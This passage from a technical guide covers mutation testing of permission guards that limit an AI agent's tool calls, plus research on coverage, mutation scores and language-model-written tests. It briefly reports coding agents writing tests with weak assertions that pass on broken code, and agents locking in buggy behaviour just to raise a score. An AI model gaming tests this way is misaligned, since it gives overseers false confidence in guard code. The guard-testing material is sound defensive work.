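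Hill's numbers come from one system, and Hill wrote the verifier, the tests, the script and the list of exclusions. The comparison between repairing holes and testing refusals is also uneven, because repairing holes involved four repairs and four examples, while testing refusals involved 75 new tests. Those tests targeted exactly what the score counts, so much of the rise from 0.328 to 0.941 was certain in advance. Hill acknowledges this, but did not try putting the same effort into other kinds of test.

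The low starting score is firmer evidence. Hill later found only two pieces of dead code and three statements that no bundle could reach, so refusals that no bundle could trigger probably account for few of the 75 survivors. The script never changes a comparison or a boundary, so even its best score doesn't show that the tests would catch a wrong `>=`. The script also doesn't include mutants modelled on security faults. Whether high scores go with finding real faults is a separate empirical question.

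### Run time and tools

A simple estimate of the cost is

run time ≈ number of mutants × time to run the tests once.

Trail of Bits gives an example in which running a five-minute test suite on 1,000 mutants takes 83 hours. Analyzing a guard usually takes much less time. Hill's run of 143 mutants took 5 minutes and 46 seconds on an Apple M4 computer, or about 2.4 seconds per mutant. A team can therefore run the analysis on the guard's own files even if the rest of the agent's software is far too large to analyze this way.

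The tool can save time by moving on from a mutant as soon as one test fails. It can also run a small set of relevant tests first and try the full set only on the mutants that survive. A third option is to start with the most drastic mutants. An earlier Trail of Bits tool, slither-mutate, first replaces a statement with one that aborts the program, then deletes the statement, and only then tries subtler changes such as swapping operators. If a drastic change to a line survives, slither-mutate skips the subtler ones on that line, since the tests evidently don't check it. Once the team has improved the tests, it has to run the tool again to try the skipped mutants.

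Trail of Bits released two tools in 2026, mewt and MuTON. Mewt supports several languages, including Rust, Go and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. MuTON builds on mewt and supports the languages of the TON blockchain. Both parse the code, so they can change statements that span several lines, which older tools based on text patterns could not. MuTON stores every mutant and result in a database, so a team can interrupt a long run, resume it later and list only the surviving mutants in the guard's files.

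Alimadadi and Gharachorlu name mutmut, MutPy and Cosmic Ray as existing tools for Python. OntoCode used cargo-mutants for its Rust code. These tools apply general operators and don't distinguish refusals from other statements, so a script like the one above is still useful alongside them.

AI agents can help read the surviving mutants and write the missing tests, but both jobs need supervision. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents often write tests that look thorough but have weak assertions, so they pass on the broken code as well as the original. The agents tested what a function should do but rarely tested what it should not do or what should stay unchanged, and those tests matter most for a guard.

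Trail of Bits warns that an agent that writes tests just to kill surviving mutants may treat the current code as correct. Suppose the programmer of the refund guard had typed `>=` instead of `>` by mistake. The mutant with `>` would survive, and the agent could kill it by asserting that the guard denies a refund of exactly 100. The mutation score would rise, but the new test would fail once someone corrected the guard. The agent should take each expected verdict from the written policy, and ask a person if the policy doesn't specify one.

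## Choosing mutants that resemble security faults

General mutation operators change arithmetic, comparisons and whole statements, but some serious guard faults involve none of these changes. If someone adds `send_email` to `ALLOWED_TOOLS` in the refund guard, the function stays the same, but the guard now lets the agent send emails. A mutation tool that only swaps operators and deletes statements never makes this mutant. The five repaired tests wouldn't catch it either, because the only unlisted tool they try is `store_credit`. If a guard reads its rules from a separate file, a mutation tool that changes only program code won't mutate any of those rules.

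Excess permissions also tend to go unnoticed. Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, notes that a system that grants too much access behaves normally, so nobody complains. A configuration mistake led to a breach at the bank Capital One that affected more than 100 million people, and the bank discovered the breach four months after the mistake.

### Mutating the policy

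One remedy is to mutate the policy instead of the program. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) does this for policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules. An XACML rule permits or denies requests, which is called its effect. Its target, sometimes together with a condition, determines which requests it applies to. A combining algorithm settles conflicts between rules, for example by letting the first applicable rule decide. Eight of the paper's 11 mutation operators make a target or condition always true or never true, which widens a rule or switches it off. Another flips a rule's effect, and the last two change the combining algorithm.

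Changing the algorithm can have drastic effects. One of Martin and Xie's examples denies three named accounts a certain kind of access to an item, then permits every other request for it. If permissions override denials, the last rule gives those three accounts access too.

The shop's policy, leaving aside the session total, could take the same form:

1. Deny a refund to anyone but the customer in the session.
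2. Deny a refund above 100.
3. Allow a refund.

The first rule that applies decides, and the guard denies any call that no rule covers. The five repaired tests give these results on mutants of the policy:

| Operator | Mutants | Killed | Equivalent | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a rule's effect | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove a rule | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply a rule to every tool | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
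| Let any permission win, or any denial | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add a rule that allows `send_email` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score is 8 ÷ (12 − 3), or 0.89. Extending either denial to every tool changes nothing, because the guard already denies every tool except `refund`. If the shop later let the agent add loyalty points, the mutant that extends the limit would block large credits of points, so it would no longer be equivalent. To kill the surviving mutant, a test has to try every unlisted tool the agent has, not just one.

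Tests 1 and 5 are functional tests, which check that permitted refunds work. On their own, they would kill only the two mutants that block every refund and miss the seven that allow too much, for a score of 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22. *Testing Security Policies* (2007) explains that functional tests exercise many security mechanisms they were not written to test. *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* proposes adapting such tests automatically, using mutated policies.

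Martin and Xie applied their operators to 11 policies, producing 906 mutants. They compared three sets of requests. The first had 50 random requests per policy, and the second was a small subset of the first that kept the same coverage. A tool generated the third by flipping each rule's effect and looking for a request that got different results under the two versions of the policy.

| Requests | Average number | Rule coverage | Mutants killed |
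|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selected from the random ones | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Generated by flipping effects | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

A mutant counted as killed if any request got a different response, so these figures apply only if someone checks every response. Even so, requests that reached nearly every rule missed two fifths of the mutants.

The requests killed fewer than 11% of the mutants with a changed combining algorithm. To kill one, a request usually has to trigger two rules that disagree, and a set chosen to reach each rule once may contain no such request. Martin and Xie suggest that many of these mutants may also be equivalent to the original policy, and their counts support this. One sample policy has two rules and 64 mutants. By the paper's formulas, the other nine operators could make at most 22 of these, so at least 42 must have changed a combining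 algorithm. Several of the standard algorithms are interchangeable, so the averages probably understate how well the requests detect faults.

None of the 11 operators adds a rule, but *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) includes one that does. Its other operators remove a rule, change its type (such as from permission to prohibition), replace one of its parameters, or narrow a parameter to a subcategory. The paper defines each operator once for many policy languages, so the same operator can produce quite different faults depending on how a policy is written. In one version of the paper's library policy, with rules such as "students may borrow books on working days", replacing a parameter can change who may borrow. Another version assigns people to roles in separate rules, and replacing a parameter there can turn a student into the director,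 who may create accounts. If a guard has some rules that assign agents to roles and others that assign roles to tools, its tests have to cover both kinds.

A team short of time can start with the operators whose mutants are hardest to kill. *Mutation Analysis for Security Tests Qualification* (Mouelhi, Le Traon and Baudry, 2007) ranks its operators this way on a library program. Policies may also require actions, such as logging every refusal, and Elrakaiby, Mouelhi and Le Traon defined separate operators for these obligations.

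### Mutants that behave like known vulnerabilities

Policy mutants don't represent mistakes in the code that applies the policy. For those mistakes, researchers have designed operators that imitate common security bugs in Java and C programs. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni et al., 2023) reports that this work showed general operators are unlikely to exercise the security-related parts of a program. But someone has to work out each bug pattern for the specialised operators by hand, so they cover only a few types of vulnerability, and developers may find the resulting mutants unrealistic.

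Garg and colleagues instead generated many mutants and looked for those that behave like known vulnerabilities. They used 45 vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with a repair and at least one test that fails without it. A mutant of the repaired code mimics a vulnerability if it fails exactly the same tests as the vulnerable version. Only 3.9% of the mutants did so, but together they mimicked 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities (56%). Another 15 vulnerabilities shared at least one failing test with a mutant but had no exact match.

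In both of the paper's detailed examples, the fix was a check that rejects bad input by throwing an exception, much as a guard refuses an action. One check stopped a program from looping forever on certain files, and the mutant disabled it by changing `<` to `==`. The other rejected unsafe web addresses, and the mutant passed it the wrong variable. The first change is an ordinary comparison swap, so a general tool will also produce some mutants that resemble security faults, but they are difficult to find among all the others.

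The mutants came from μBERT, a tool that hides a piece of code, such as a variable name, and has a language model predict five likely replacements. Nobody has to anticipate each mistake and design a mutation operator for it. If μBERT hid `session_customer` in the refund guard's third check, the model might predict `customer`. The condition would then be `customer != customer`, which is never true, so the guard would refund anyone.

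Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which mutants mimic a vulnerability, so that testers need not run every mutant. Its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.51. In a batch of 1,000 mutants with 39 mimics, it would select about 25 mutants, including 20 of the mimics, and miss the other 19. This would save a lot of work, but a team that relied on the classifier alone would have serious gaps in its testing. Whether a mutant counts as a mimic depends on the tests. Many of the vulnerabilities had only one failing test, and a second test might have shown that the mutant behaved differently from the vulnerability.

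A team can apply the same idea to its own guard. For each false allow it has repaired, except those it has set aside for the final check, it keeps the mutants that fail the same tests as the old code. A team without a history of faults can describe a concern to a language model and ask for faults that match it, as Meta's ACH system (2025) does. For the refund guard, the concern could be one row from the list of refusals, such as refunds to other customers. Someone still has to compare each suggested fault with the policy, because a change that breaks no rule doesn't represent a security fault.

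### Mutating the guard or what it reads

When a team mutates the guard code, a surviving mutant reveals a gap in the tests. The team can also mutate the calls the guard checks, turning permitted calls into forbidden ones. This measures the guard rather than its tests, and each forbidden call that gets through reveals a gap in the guard.

*Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (Bonett, Kafle and colleagues, 2018) applied the second approach to tools that search Android apps for leaks of private data. Its system, μSE, inserts small leaks, such as code that copies calendar entries to the device's log, throughout real apps. It discards the leaks that never run, then runs the tool on the apps. People then examine the leaks the tool missed to find out why it missed them.

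This kind of analysis revealed 13 undocumented flaws in FlowDroid, a widely used tool. For example, FlowDroid didn't support fragments, a type of app module that more than 90% of popular Android apps use. At least 13 research tools had extended or used that version, and none of their developers acknowledged the limitation.

*Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (Ami, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) extended the study with 4,385 working leaks in eight more apps and found 12 flaws in two other tools. Each of the 25 flaws appeared in at least two of the seven tools tested, even where the tools shared no code. Some repaired flaws came back in later versions, which is a good reason to repeat such tests after every update. A later system, MASC, applies the same approach to tools that detect misuse of cryptography.

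For the refund guard, a tester could start with a permitted refund of 60 to Ana, then change the customer to Ben, change the tool, or repeat the call. The guard denies the first two variations but allows the repeated call, which exposes the missing check on the session total. This experiment doesn't measure the guard's tests, because removing every assertion from them wouldn't change the result.

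The tester also has to confirm that the policy forbids each changed call, much as μSE discards leaks that never run. A changed call that the policy still permits would make a correct guard look faulty. Bonett and colleagues deliberately made their leaks imitate malicious behaviour, and the changed calls should do the same if the agent looks for gaps in the guard.

### Results for agent policy code

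Three studies from 2026 apply mutation to policies or to the programs that enforce them. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models to turn written access rules into a graph of permissions, prohibitions and obligations. A separate verifier program compares the graph with the original sentences. Habib and colleagues mutated the graphs to measure how many errors the verifier detects, so their results don't measure a running guard or its tests.

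Habib and colleagues used eight mutation operators, which included removing a permission, adding one, replacing the permitted operation and granting something that another rule denies. Their verifier initially detected 855 of the 918 mutants made from four documents (93.1%). Sixty of the 63 it missed were added permissions. The verifier checked that the graph reflected every sentence, but not that every permission came from a sentence. After they added this check, it detected 915 (99.7%).

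That score should be read with some caution, because Habib and colleagues designed each operator to test one of the verifier's own checks. They therefore added four operators based on mistakes their language models had made. The verifier detected at least 96.7% of the mutants from three of these, but only 11 of 120 from the fourth, which replaces the object of a permission with the broader category it belongs to. For example, permission to see a patient's identification number becomes permission to see the whole record, including the password. The graph is still well formed and free of contradictions, so the verifier accepts it. A simple extra check that looks for a narrower object named in the source sentence found 114 of the 120, but it also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of the correct permissions for review.

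Habib and colleagues then grouped the results of all 12 operators by the harm each fault would cause:

| Effect of the fault | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allows too much, and breaks a structural rule | 438 of 438 | 100% |
| Allows too much, but looks plausible | 69 of 183 | 37.7% |
| Blocks too much | 593 of 597 | 99.3% |
| Duplicates an existing permission | 120 of 120 | 100% |

In total, the verifier detected 1,220 of 1,338 mutants, or 91%. Nearly all the mutants it missed allow too much. This is the most serious weakness, and the overall score does not show it. A team should therefore calculate separate scores for mutants that cause false allows and mutants that cause false blocks.

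Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, studied a real guard that allows, denies or escalates an agent's file operations on Linux. The guard gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test table. Jing then hand-wrote 50 mutants of the guard's decision code and ran that table and several other sets of tests on them. The tests killed 46 of the mutants (92%).

Three of the four surviving mutants pointed to missing test cases that the table's perfect score did not reveal. One mutant lacked an entry in the list of privileged programs, another used a different rule for choosing between overlapping folders, and the third compared file paths without following links.

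The fourth survivor depended on which files were present during the test. Deleting one file from the test folder killed it and raised the score from 92% to 94%, although neither the guard nor the tests had changed. If a guard examines real files, every mutation run therefore needs the same set of files.

Jing also found that, in an earlier round, comparing only verdicts had missed six mutants that changed the stated reason for a decision but not the decision itself. Tests that checked the reasons caught five of them. Jing wrote the guard's rules, the test cases and the mutants, so all three could share oversights.

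In the third study, Waghmare and Sufi removed five protections from a program that handles agents' tool calls. The tests caught every removal, but only two tests detected when the program did not keep track of which calls it had already completed, a fault that could result in the same payment being made twice.

They also found a fault that none of the five removals could have revealed. One part of their software checks the evidence that a new supplier can replace an old one. When they tried all 160 combinations in a small set of possible records, this check accepted a record with no test results, which is a vacuous pass.

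### Operators for a tool-permission guard

A general mutation tool is still useful for boundary faults, such as swapping `>` and `>=`. The nine operators below add faults that such a tool may not produce. Some of the examples assume features that the refund guard doesn't have yet, such as a session total.

| Operator | Example in the refund guard | Fault it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a refusal | Remove the customer check | A missing check |
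| Add a permission | Put `send_email` on the list of tools | An excess permission |
| Loosen a comparison | Compare only the first letters of the two names | A check that is too lenient |
| Use the wrong value | Compare `customer` with itself | A check that can never refuse |
| Extend a refusal | Apply the limit of 100 to loyalty points | A false block |
| Reverse precedence | Approve long-standing customers before checking the limit | A permission that overrides a denial |
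| Allow on error | Allow a refund with a missing amount | A guard that fails open |
| Forget an earlier event | Reset the session total after each refund | Lost state |
| Keep an approval | Let the agent use one approval twice | A permission that lasts too long |

The repaired tests would miss the third mutant. They use Ben as the other customer, and his name starts with a different letter from Ana's, so the guard still denies the refund. A refund to Amir in Ana's session would expose the fault. The broader-category mutants in Habib and colleagues' study also suggest testing forbidden actions that closely resemble permitted ones.

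The number of mutants grows with the size of the policy, not the size of the program. If the shop's agent has 12 tools, the second operator makes 11 mutants, one for each tool that is not on the list. A single loop over those tools kills all 11 mutants if it asserts that the guard denies each tool.

The person who writes the tests shouldn't choose all the operators, or the tests and operators will reflect the same assumptions. Someone else can add two or three operators based on faults that occurred in this guard or a similar one, as Habib and colleagues did with their models' mistakes.

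None of the nine operators represents a disagreement between the guard and the payment program, because that fault doesn't lie in the guard alone. A team can imitate this fault by leaving the guard unchanged and mutating how the payment program reads an approved call, for example by changing the currency.

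## Whether coverage and mutation scores predict the discovery of real faults

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and a mutation score measures how many planted faults they catch. Teams that raise either number hope their tests will catch more of the mistakes programmers actually make. Researchers have studied whether this happens for decades, at first mostly on small Pascal, Fortran and C programs and more recently on large open-source Java projects. Their conclusions often contradict each other, but differences in which test sets the studies compared explain many of the contradictions.

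### Why the number of tests gets in the way

Most of these studies follow the procedure set out in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Researchers take a program with a large collection of tests and make faulty versions of the program by planting faults or undoing past repairs. They draw many smaller test sets from the collection, measure each set's coverage and count how many faulty versions it catches. Then they calculate the correlation between coverage and the number of faulty versions caught. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no consistent relation, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. Inozemtseva and Holmes call correlations below 0.4 low, from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and from 0.7 to 0.9 high.

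The number of tests can make coverage correlate with fault detection even if coverage itself contributes nothing. Adding a test can raise both coverage and the number of faults caught, and it can't lower either, so large test sets tend to do well on both measures and small ones tend to do badly.

The refund guard is small enough to show this in full. Its five repaired tests can form 31 different test sets, from single tests up to all five. Here is how those sets do against the four mutants from the earlier mutation analysis:

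| Tests in the set | Number of sets | Average line coverage | Average share of mutants killed | Correlation at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 49% | 20% | −0.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 69% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 81% | 60% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5 | 91% | 80% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | – |

The correlation between coverage and mutants killed is 0.81 across all 31 sets, but never above 0.61 among sets of equal size. For single tests it is negative, because Test 1 runs four of the seven lines and kills no mutants, while Test 2 runs two lines and kills one.

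These correlations have two possible explanations. Coverage may add little information about a test set's quality once its size is known. Or writing tests for uncovered lines may be how a test set becomes both larger and better, in which case holding size fixed removes most of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. We can't tell which explanation is right from the correlations alone.

### Two answers about coverage in 2014

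Inozemtseva and Holmes applied the procedure to five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They drew 1,000 random test sets of each size, from 3 tests up to 3,000, or 31,000 sets in all. They measured each set's effectiveness by the share of mutants it killed. They used Kendall's correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 if both measures put the test sets in the same order.

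When test sets of different sizes were compared together, the correlation between line coverage and mutants killed was between 0.81 and 0.95 in all five programs. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was always lower, and usually low to moderate. In Joda Time, a library for dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. In Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets. Branch coverage and a stricter measure of condition coverage gave nearly the same results as line coverage.

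They also divided the number of mutants killed by the number the tests had executed, which measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they run. For HSQLDB, a database, the correlation between coverage and this measure was −0.35 even before they controlled for test set size. The HSQLDB test sets with more coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but checked little of it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target. They suggested mutation score as a possible replacement, but their data can't support this because they defined effectiveness as killing mutants. They also treated every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants. The study therefore provides no evidence about the faults that were hardest for the developers' tests to catch. *Should We Use Mutation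 Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a post by a mutation analysis researcher, expressed concern about how programmers were discussing the paper online and pointed out that coverage and mutation score were strongly related in the same data when test suite size was ignored.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, presented at the same conference. They argued that developers rarely choose between several test sets for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is good enough. So they took Java projects from GitHub with their existing tests and treated each project as a single data point. Across 232 projects, line coverage accounted for 94% of the variation in mutation score. For automatically generated tests, the figure was 72%. Once coverage was known, the size of the test set added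 little to the prediction.

The 94% is probably somewhat inflated, because Gopinath and colleagues forced their fitted line through zero, which usually raises this statistic. Their rank correlation of 0.82 doesn't depend on that choice, but it is higher because coverage limits the mutation score. No test can kill a mutant on a line it never runs, so a project with 10% coverage is bound to have a low mutation score. Projects on GitHub range from almost no coverage to full coverage, and over such a range this limit alone produces a strong correlation.

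Neither study counted failures that reached users, but one by Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong did. As summarised in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016), it found that field problems fell steadily as coverage rose, while testing effort grew exponentially.

### Whether real faults resemble mutants

The two 2014 studies of coverage depend on the assumption that tests which kill mutants also catch real faults. Andrews and two colleagues (2005) compared mutants against known faults in several programs and found the two similar. Faults planted by hand differed from real ones and seemed harder to detect. If that holds for guards, a score on hand-written mutants, such as the 50 that Jing wrote for a file guard, may understate how many real faults the tests would catch.

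In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) made the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 357 faults that developers had repaired in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. The faults became part of Defects4J, a public collection used in many later studies. For each fault, they built two test sets that were identical except for one test that exposed the fault, and ran both sets on mutants of the repaired program. If the extra test killed mutants that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. A developer who wrote a test to kill those mutants might well have caught the fault too.

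By this definition, 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants from common operators, usually to only a couple of mutants each. Swapped comparisons and deleted statements were among the changes most often coupled to real faults. Another 10% of the faults would have needed a stronger or new operator, such as one that swaps two arguments of a call. The remaining 17%, which included faults fixed by replacing an algorithm, were not coupled to any mutants, and no simple operator would have helped.

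In 258 of the 480 pairs of test sets (some faults had several exposing tests), the test that exposed the fault didn't increase line coverage, because another test already ran the faulty code without detecting the fault. Across test sets, mutation score also correlated more strongly with the number of real faults found than line coverage did.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) graded how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real faults. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault, and about 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. These percentages depend on how a study defines coupling, as the gap between 51% and 73% illustrates.

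The definition matters especially for omission faults, because Just and colleagues mutated the repaired program, which already contains any check that had been missing. The refund guard, for example, lacked a limit on the session total. In the repaired guard, a mutation tool can delete the new refusal. The test of the session total kills that mutant and the older tests miss it, so the fault is coupled by their definition. But the programmer who needs a warning has only the unrepaired guard, which has no such refusal to delete.

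Google's study avoids this problem. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined past changes that introduced high-priority faults in Google's software. They asked whether mutation analysis, run when the change was made, would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests later added with the repair kill. They report that it would have, so these mutants could have led a developer to write the missing test in time.

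Two faults in the refund guard show what this design counts. Suppose a programmer mistakenly leaves the limit at 1,000, and the guard has the original four tests. The mutant that deletes the limit refusal survives because Test 3 names the wrong customer. The repair restores the limit of 100 and adds a test that checks that the guard refuses Ana a refund of 101. That test kills the same mutant, so the surviving mutant would have pointed to this fault. The second fault is the missing session total. The test added with its repair kills none of the mutants that could be made from the old guard, so mutation analysis would have given no warning.

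Petrović and colleagues also examined whether seeing mutants changes how developers test, using data on almost 15 million mutants over six years. The more often a file's developers had been shown surviving mutants, the more test code they changed along with the file (a rank correlation of 0.9) and the fewer mutants survived in later changes. Files for which developers saw only coverage showed a slight trend in the other direction. The projects had opted in to mutation analysis, so their developers may have cared more about testing from the start. The evidence is still useful because it shows how developers respond to surviving mutants, whereas the correlation studies only compare existing test sets.

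### Correlations that can't reach 1

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which Papadakis and colleagues applied the size-controlled procedure to 231 real faults from Defects4J. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random test sets at each of 20 sizes. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was moderate to strong when they ignored size, but negligible to weak when they held size fixed. They concluded that size explained most of the apparent relation.

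Chen and colleagues showed that the method would have produced low numbers even if mutation score had been an excellent predictor. Gopinath and Holmes, who had taken opposite positions in 2014, both worked on this paper, as did Just. Their main argument is about the range of the correlation. For a single fault, a test set either detects it or doesn't, while the mutation score can take many values. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the test sets detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

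*r*max = exp(−*z*² ÷ 2) ÷ √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.5 the maximum is about 0.80. It falls to 0.58 at *p* = 0.9 and to 0.27 at *p* = 0.99. A perfect predictor could thus get a correlation that the usual scale calls low.

Random test sets often produce such extreme values of *p*. In one of the paper's examples, 23 of 6,068 available tests expose the fault. A random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with probability

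0.9²³ ≈ 0.09,

so about 91% of such sets detect the fault and the correlation can't exceed 0.56. The observed value was 0.31, more than half of the maximum. With a random fifth of the tests, more than 99% of the sets detect the fault, and the observed correlation was 0.12. For another fault, which 42% of the tests expose, practically every random set succeeded. There was no variation left to explain, and the correlation went into the results as zero.

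Chen and colleagues also had a more basic objection. Developers write tests to exercise a feature, reproduce a bug or cover a line, and the number of tests follows from that. They don't decide to write 300 tests and then pick them at random. The number also isn't well defined, since a programmer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check.

They therefore compared the measures by building up test sets for each of the 231 faults. They picked tests in random order and kept a test only if it increased coverage or, in a separate run, only if it killed a new mutant. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared test sets of equal size. Both methods beat random selection. Coverage did at least as well as mutation until the tests had covered everything they could. After that, only mutants could help choose the next test. The best strategy at every stage was to use coverage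 first and then switch to mutants.

They also removed redundant tests from sets that detected a fault. Sets that kept their full mutation score mostly still detected the fault, while sets that kept only their full coverage often missed it. This experiment resembles a decision a team might make, such as dropping slow tests of a guard because coverage stays at 100%, more closely than the correlations do.

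To summarise how well a test goal represents a fault, Chen and colleagues proposed

probabilistic coupling = tests that meet the goal and detect the fault ÷ tests that meet the goal.

Suppose the refund guard's limit check wrongly uses `>=`. Of the five repaired tests, Tests 1 and 5 reach the final `return "allow"` in the correct guard, but only Test 5 exposes the fault, so that line's coupling is 1 ÷ 2. A programmer who writes a test just to reach the line has an even chance of missing the fault. Every other line has a lower coupling. The mutant that changes `>` to `>=` has a coupling of 1, because only Test 5 kills it.

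### The 2026 replication with language models

All of these studies used tests written by people or older generators. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the work of Inozemtseva and Holmes and of Papadakis and colleagues with tests from language models. The study used 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, each in a faulty and a repaired version. Eleven models from 2025 wrote tests for both versions. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 13 configurations and 101,123 tests in total. A test exposed a bug if it passed on the repaired method and failed on the faulty one.

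They measured the relation in three ways. The pooled view mixed tests from all models, the single-model view kept each model separate, and the cross-model view gave each of the 13 configurations one data point. For the pooled and single-model views, they drew 100 methods at random, 1,000 times, and compared each draw's average scores with the share of bugs found. The table shows the correlations with real bugs found when the models had seen the repaired code. The last three columns repeat the cross-model view with the number of tests per method fixed.

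| Average score per method | Pooled | Across models | 3 tests each | 5 tests each | 10 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Mutants killed ÷ all mutants | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mutants killed ÷ mutants executed | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

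For tests from a single model, the correlations were weak throughout, and typically below 0.2 for coverage. So the scores were good for comparing the quality of different models' tests, but they poorly predicted which of one model's tests would find bugs.

The cross-model correlations rest on 13 points. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and several in the table don't. Even the 0.86 for branch coverage is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.96. Some points come from the same model in two modes, so they are not fully independent. The correlations also depend on how the scores are averaged. When Zhao and colleagues pooled the mutants from all methods before calculating the raw mutation score, which gave large methods more weight, its correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

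The way the single-model comparison works partly explains its weak results. Different draws contain different methods, so the comparison measures whether a model finds more bugs in the methods it tests more thoroughly. But some bugs are harder to trigger, and a bug can stay hidden even when its method is fully covered. The limit that Chen and colleagues described also applies, because each bug is either found or missed, and averaging over random draws leaves the correlation unchanged. In the cross-model comparison, all models are evaluated on nearly the same bugs, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

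The correlation between coverage and bugs found across models isn't a reason to push for coverage, because model ability probably drives both. A more capable model is likely to write tests that reach more branches and assertions that better specify the expected behavior. Telling a weaker model to cover more branches might raise its coverage without improving its assertions.

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that the number of tests distorted their results, unlike in the earlier studies. It correlated only weakly with mutation score and with bugs found, and holding it constant changed most cross-model values only modestly. Their explanation is that a language model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, so a complicated method gets more tests than a simple one without being better tested. In the earlier studies, a larger set was a larger random sample from the same pool, so it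 automatically contained more of everything.

#### When the code shown to the model is already wrong

The correlations in the table are for tests that models wrote from correct code. Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the faulty versions, to expose the bug already present. In all three views, including the comparison across models, coverage then correlated only weakly with bugs found.

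Their example is a Java function that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version wrongly reports that they differ if one is stored in a different type of object. A model shown the correct version wrote a test asserting that the two are equal, but when shown the faulty version, it asserted that they are not. Both tests run the function, but the second would fail if someone fixed the bug.

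Mutation analysis can't help here, because it requires every test to pass on the unchanged code. The team would have to leave out any test that exposes the bug, such as the refund guard's test of the session total, so the score would measure only the tests that missed it.

This is the replication's most important result for guard code. A team that asks a model to write tests from a guard's source code usually doesn't know whether the guard is correct, and finding out is often the purpose of the tests. High scores on such tests are evidence that they would detect later changes to the guard, but provide very little evidence about whether the guard follows the policy today. Zhao and colleagues did not test models that received a written specification without the code, which they name as future work.

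#### A study in Python

Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, used newer models and found that coverage no longer differed much between them. Ten model configurations wrote tests for 100 Python classes from four different prompts, producing 4,000 test sets. When the tests ran, line and branch coverage were close to the maximum for every model and prompt.

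Mutation scores still varied a little. The configurations' tests killed between 90.2% and 96.2% of the mutants, and tests written by people killed 88.3%. Al-Ahmad and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the models are better, because each score covers only the classes where the tests ran, and those classes differed. Neither the choice of model nor the choice of prompt affected the mutation score much, with the model accounting for about 2% of the variation and the prompt for about 0.6%.

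The study used planted mutants rather than real bugs, so it can't show whether the remaining differences in mutation score matter. It also shows why a correlation with coverage may vanish as tests improve. If nearly every test set has close to full coverage, coverage can't explain why some find more bugs than others.

### Why the answers differ

Gopinath and colleagues compared whole projects, many with large amounts of untested code, and coverage is a good guide to which of these needs work. It is a poor guide to which test selection is better in the comparison by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used random selections of the same size from one project's tests. Both results can be true of the same software, as with the refund guard's tests, which gave 0.81 across all sizes and 0.10 among pairs.

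Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern within a single study. Their scores separated models that differed a lot in ability, but not test sets from the same model. A correlation describes the group of test sets it was measured on, and it changes with how much those sets differ and why.

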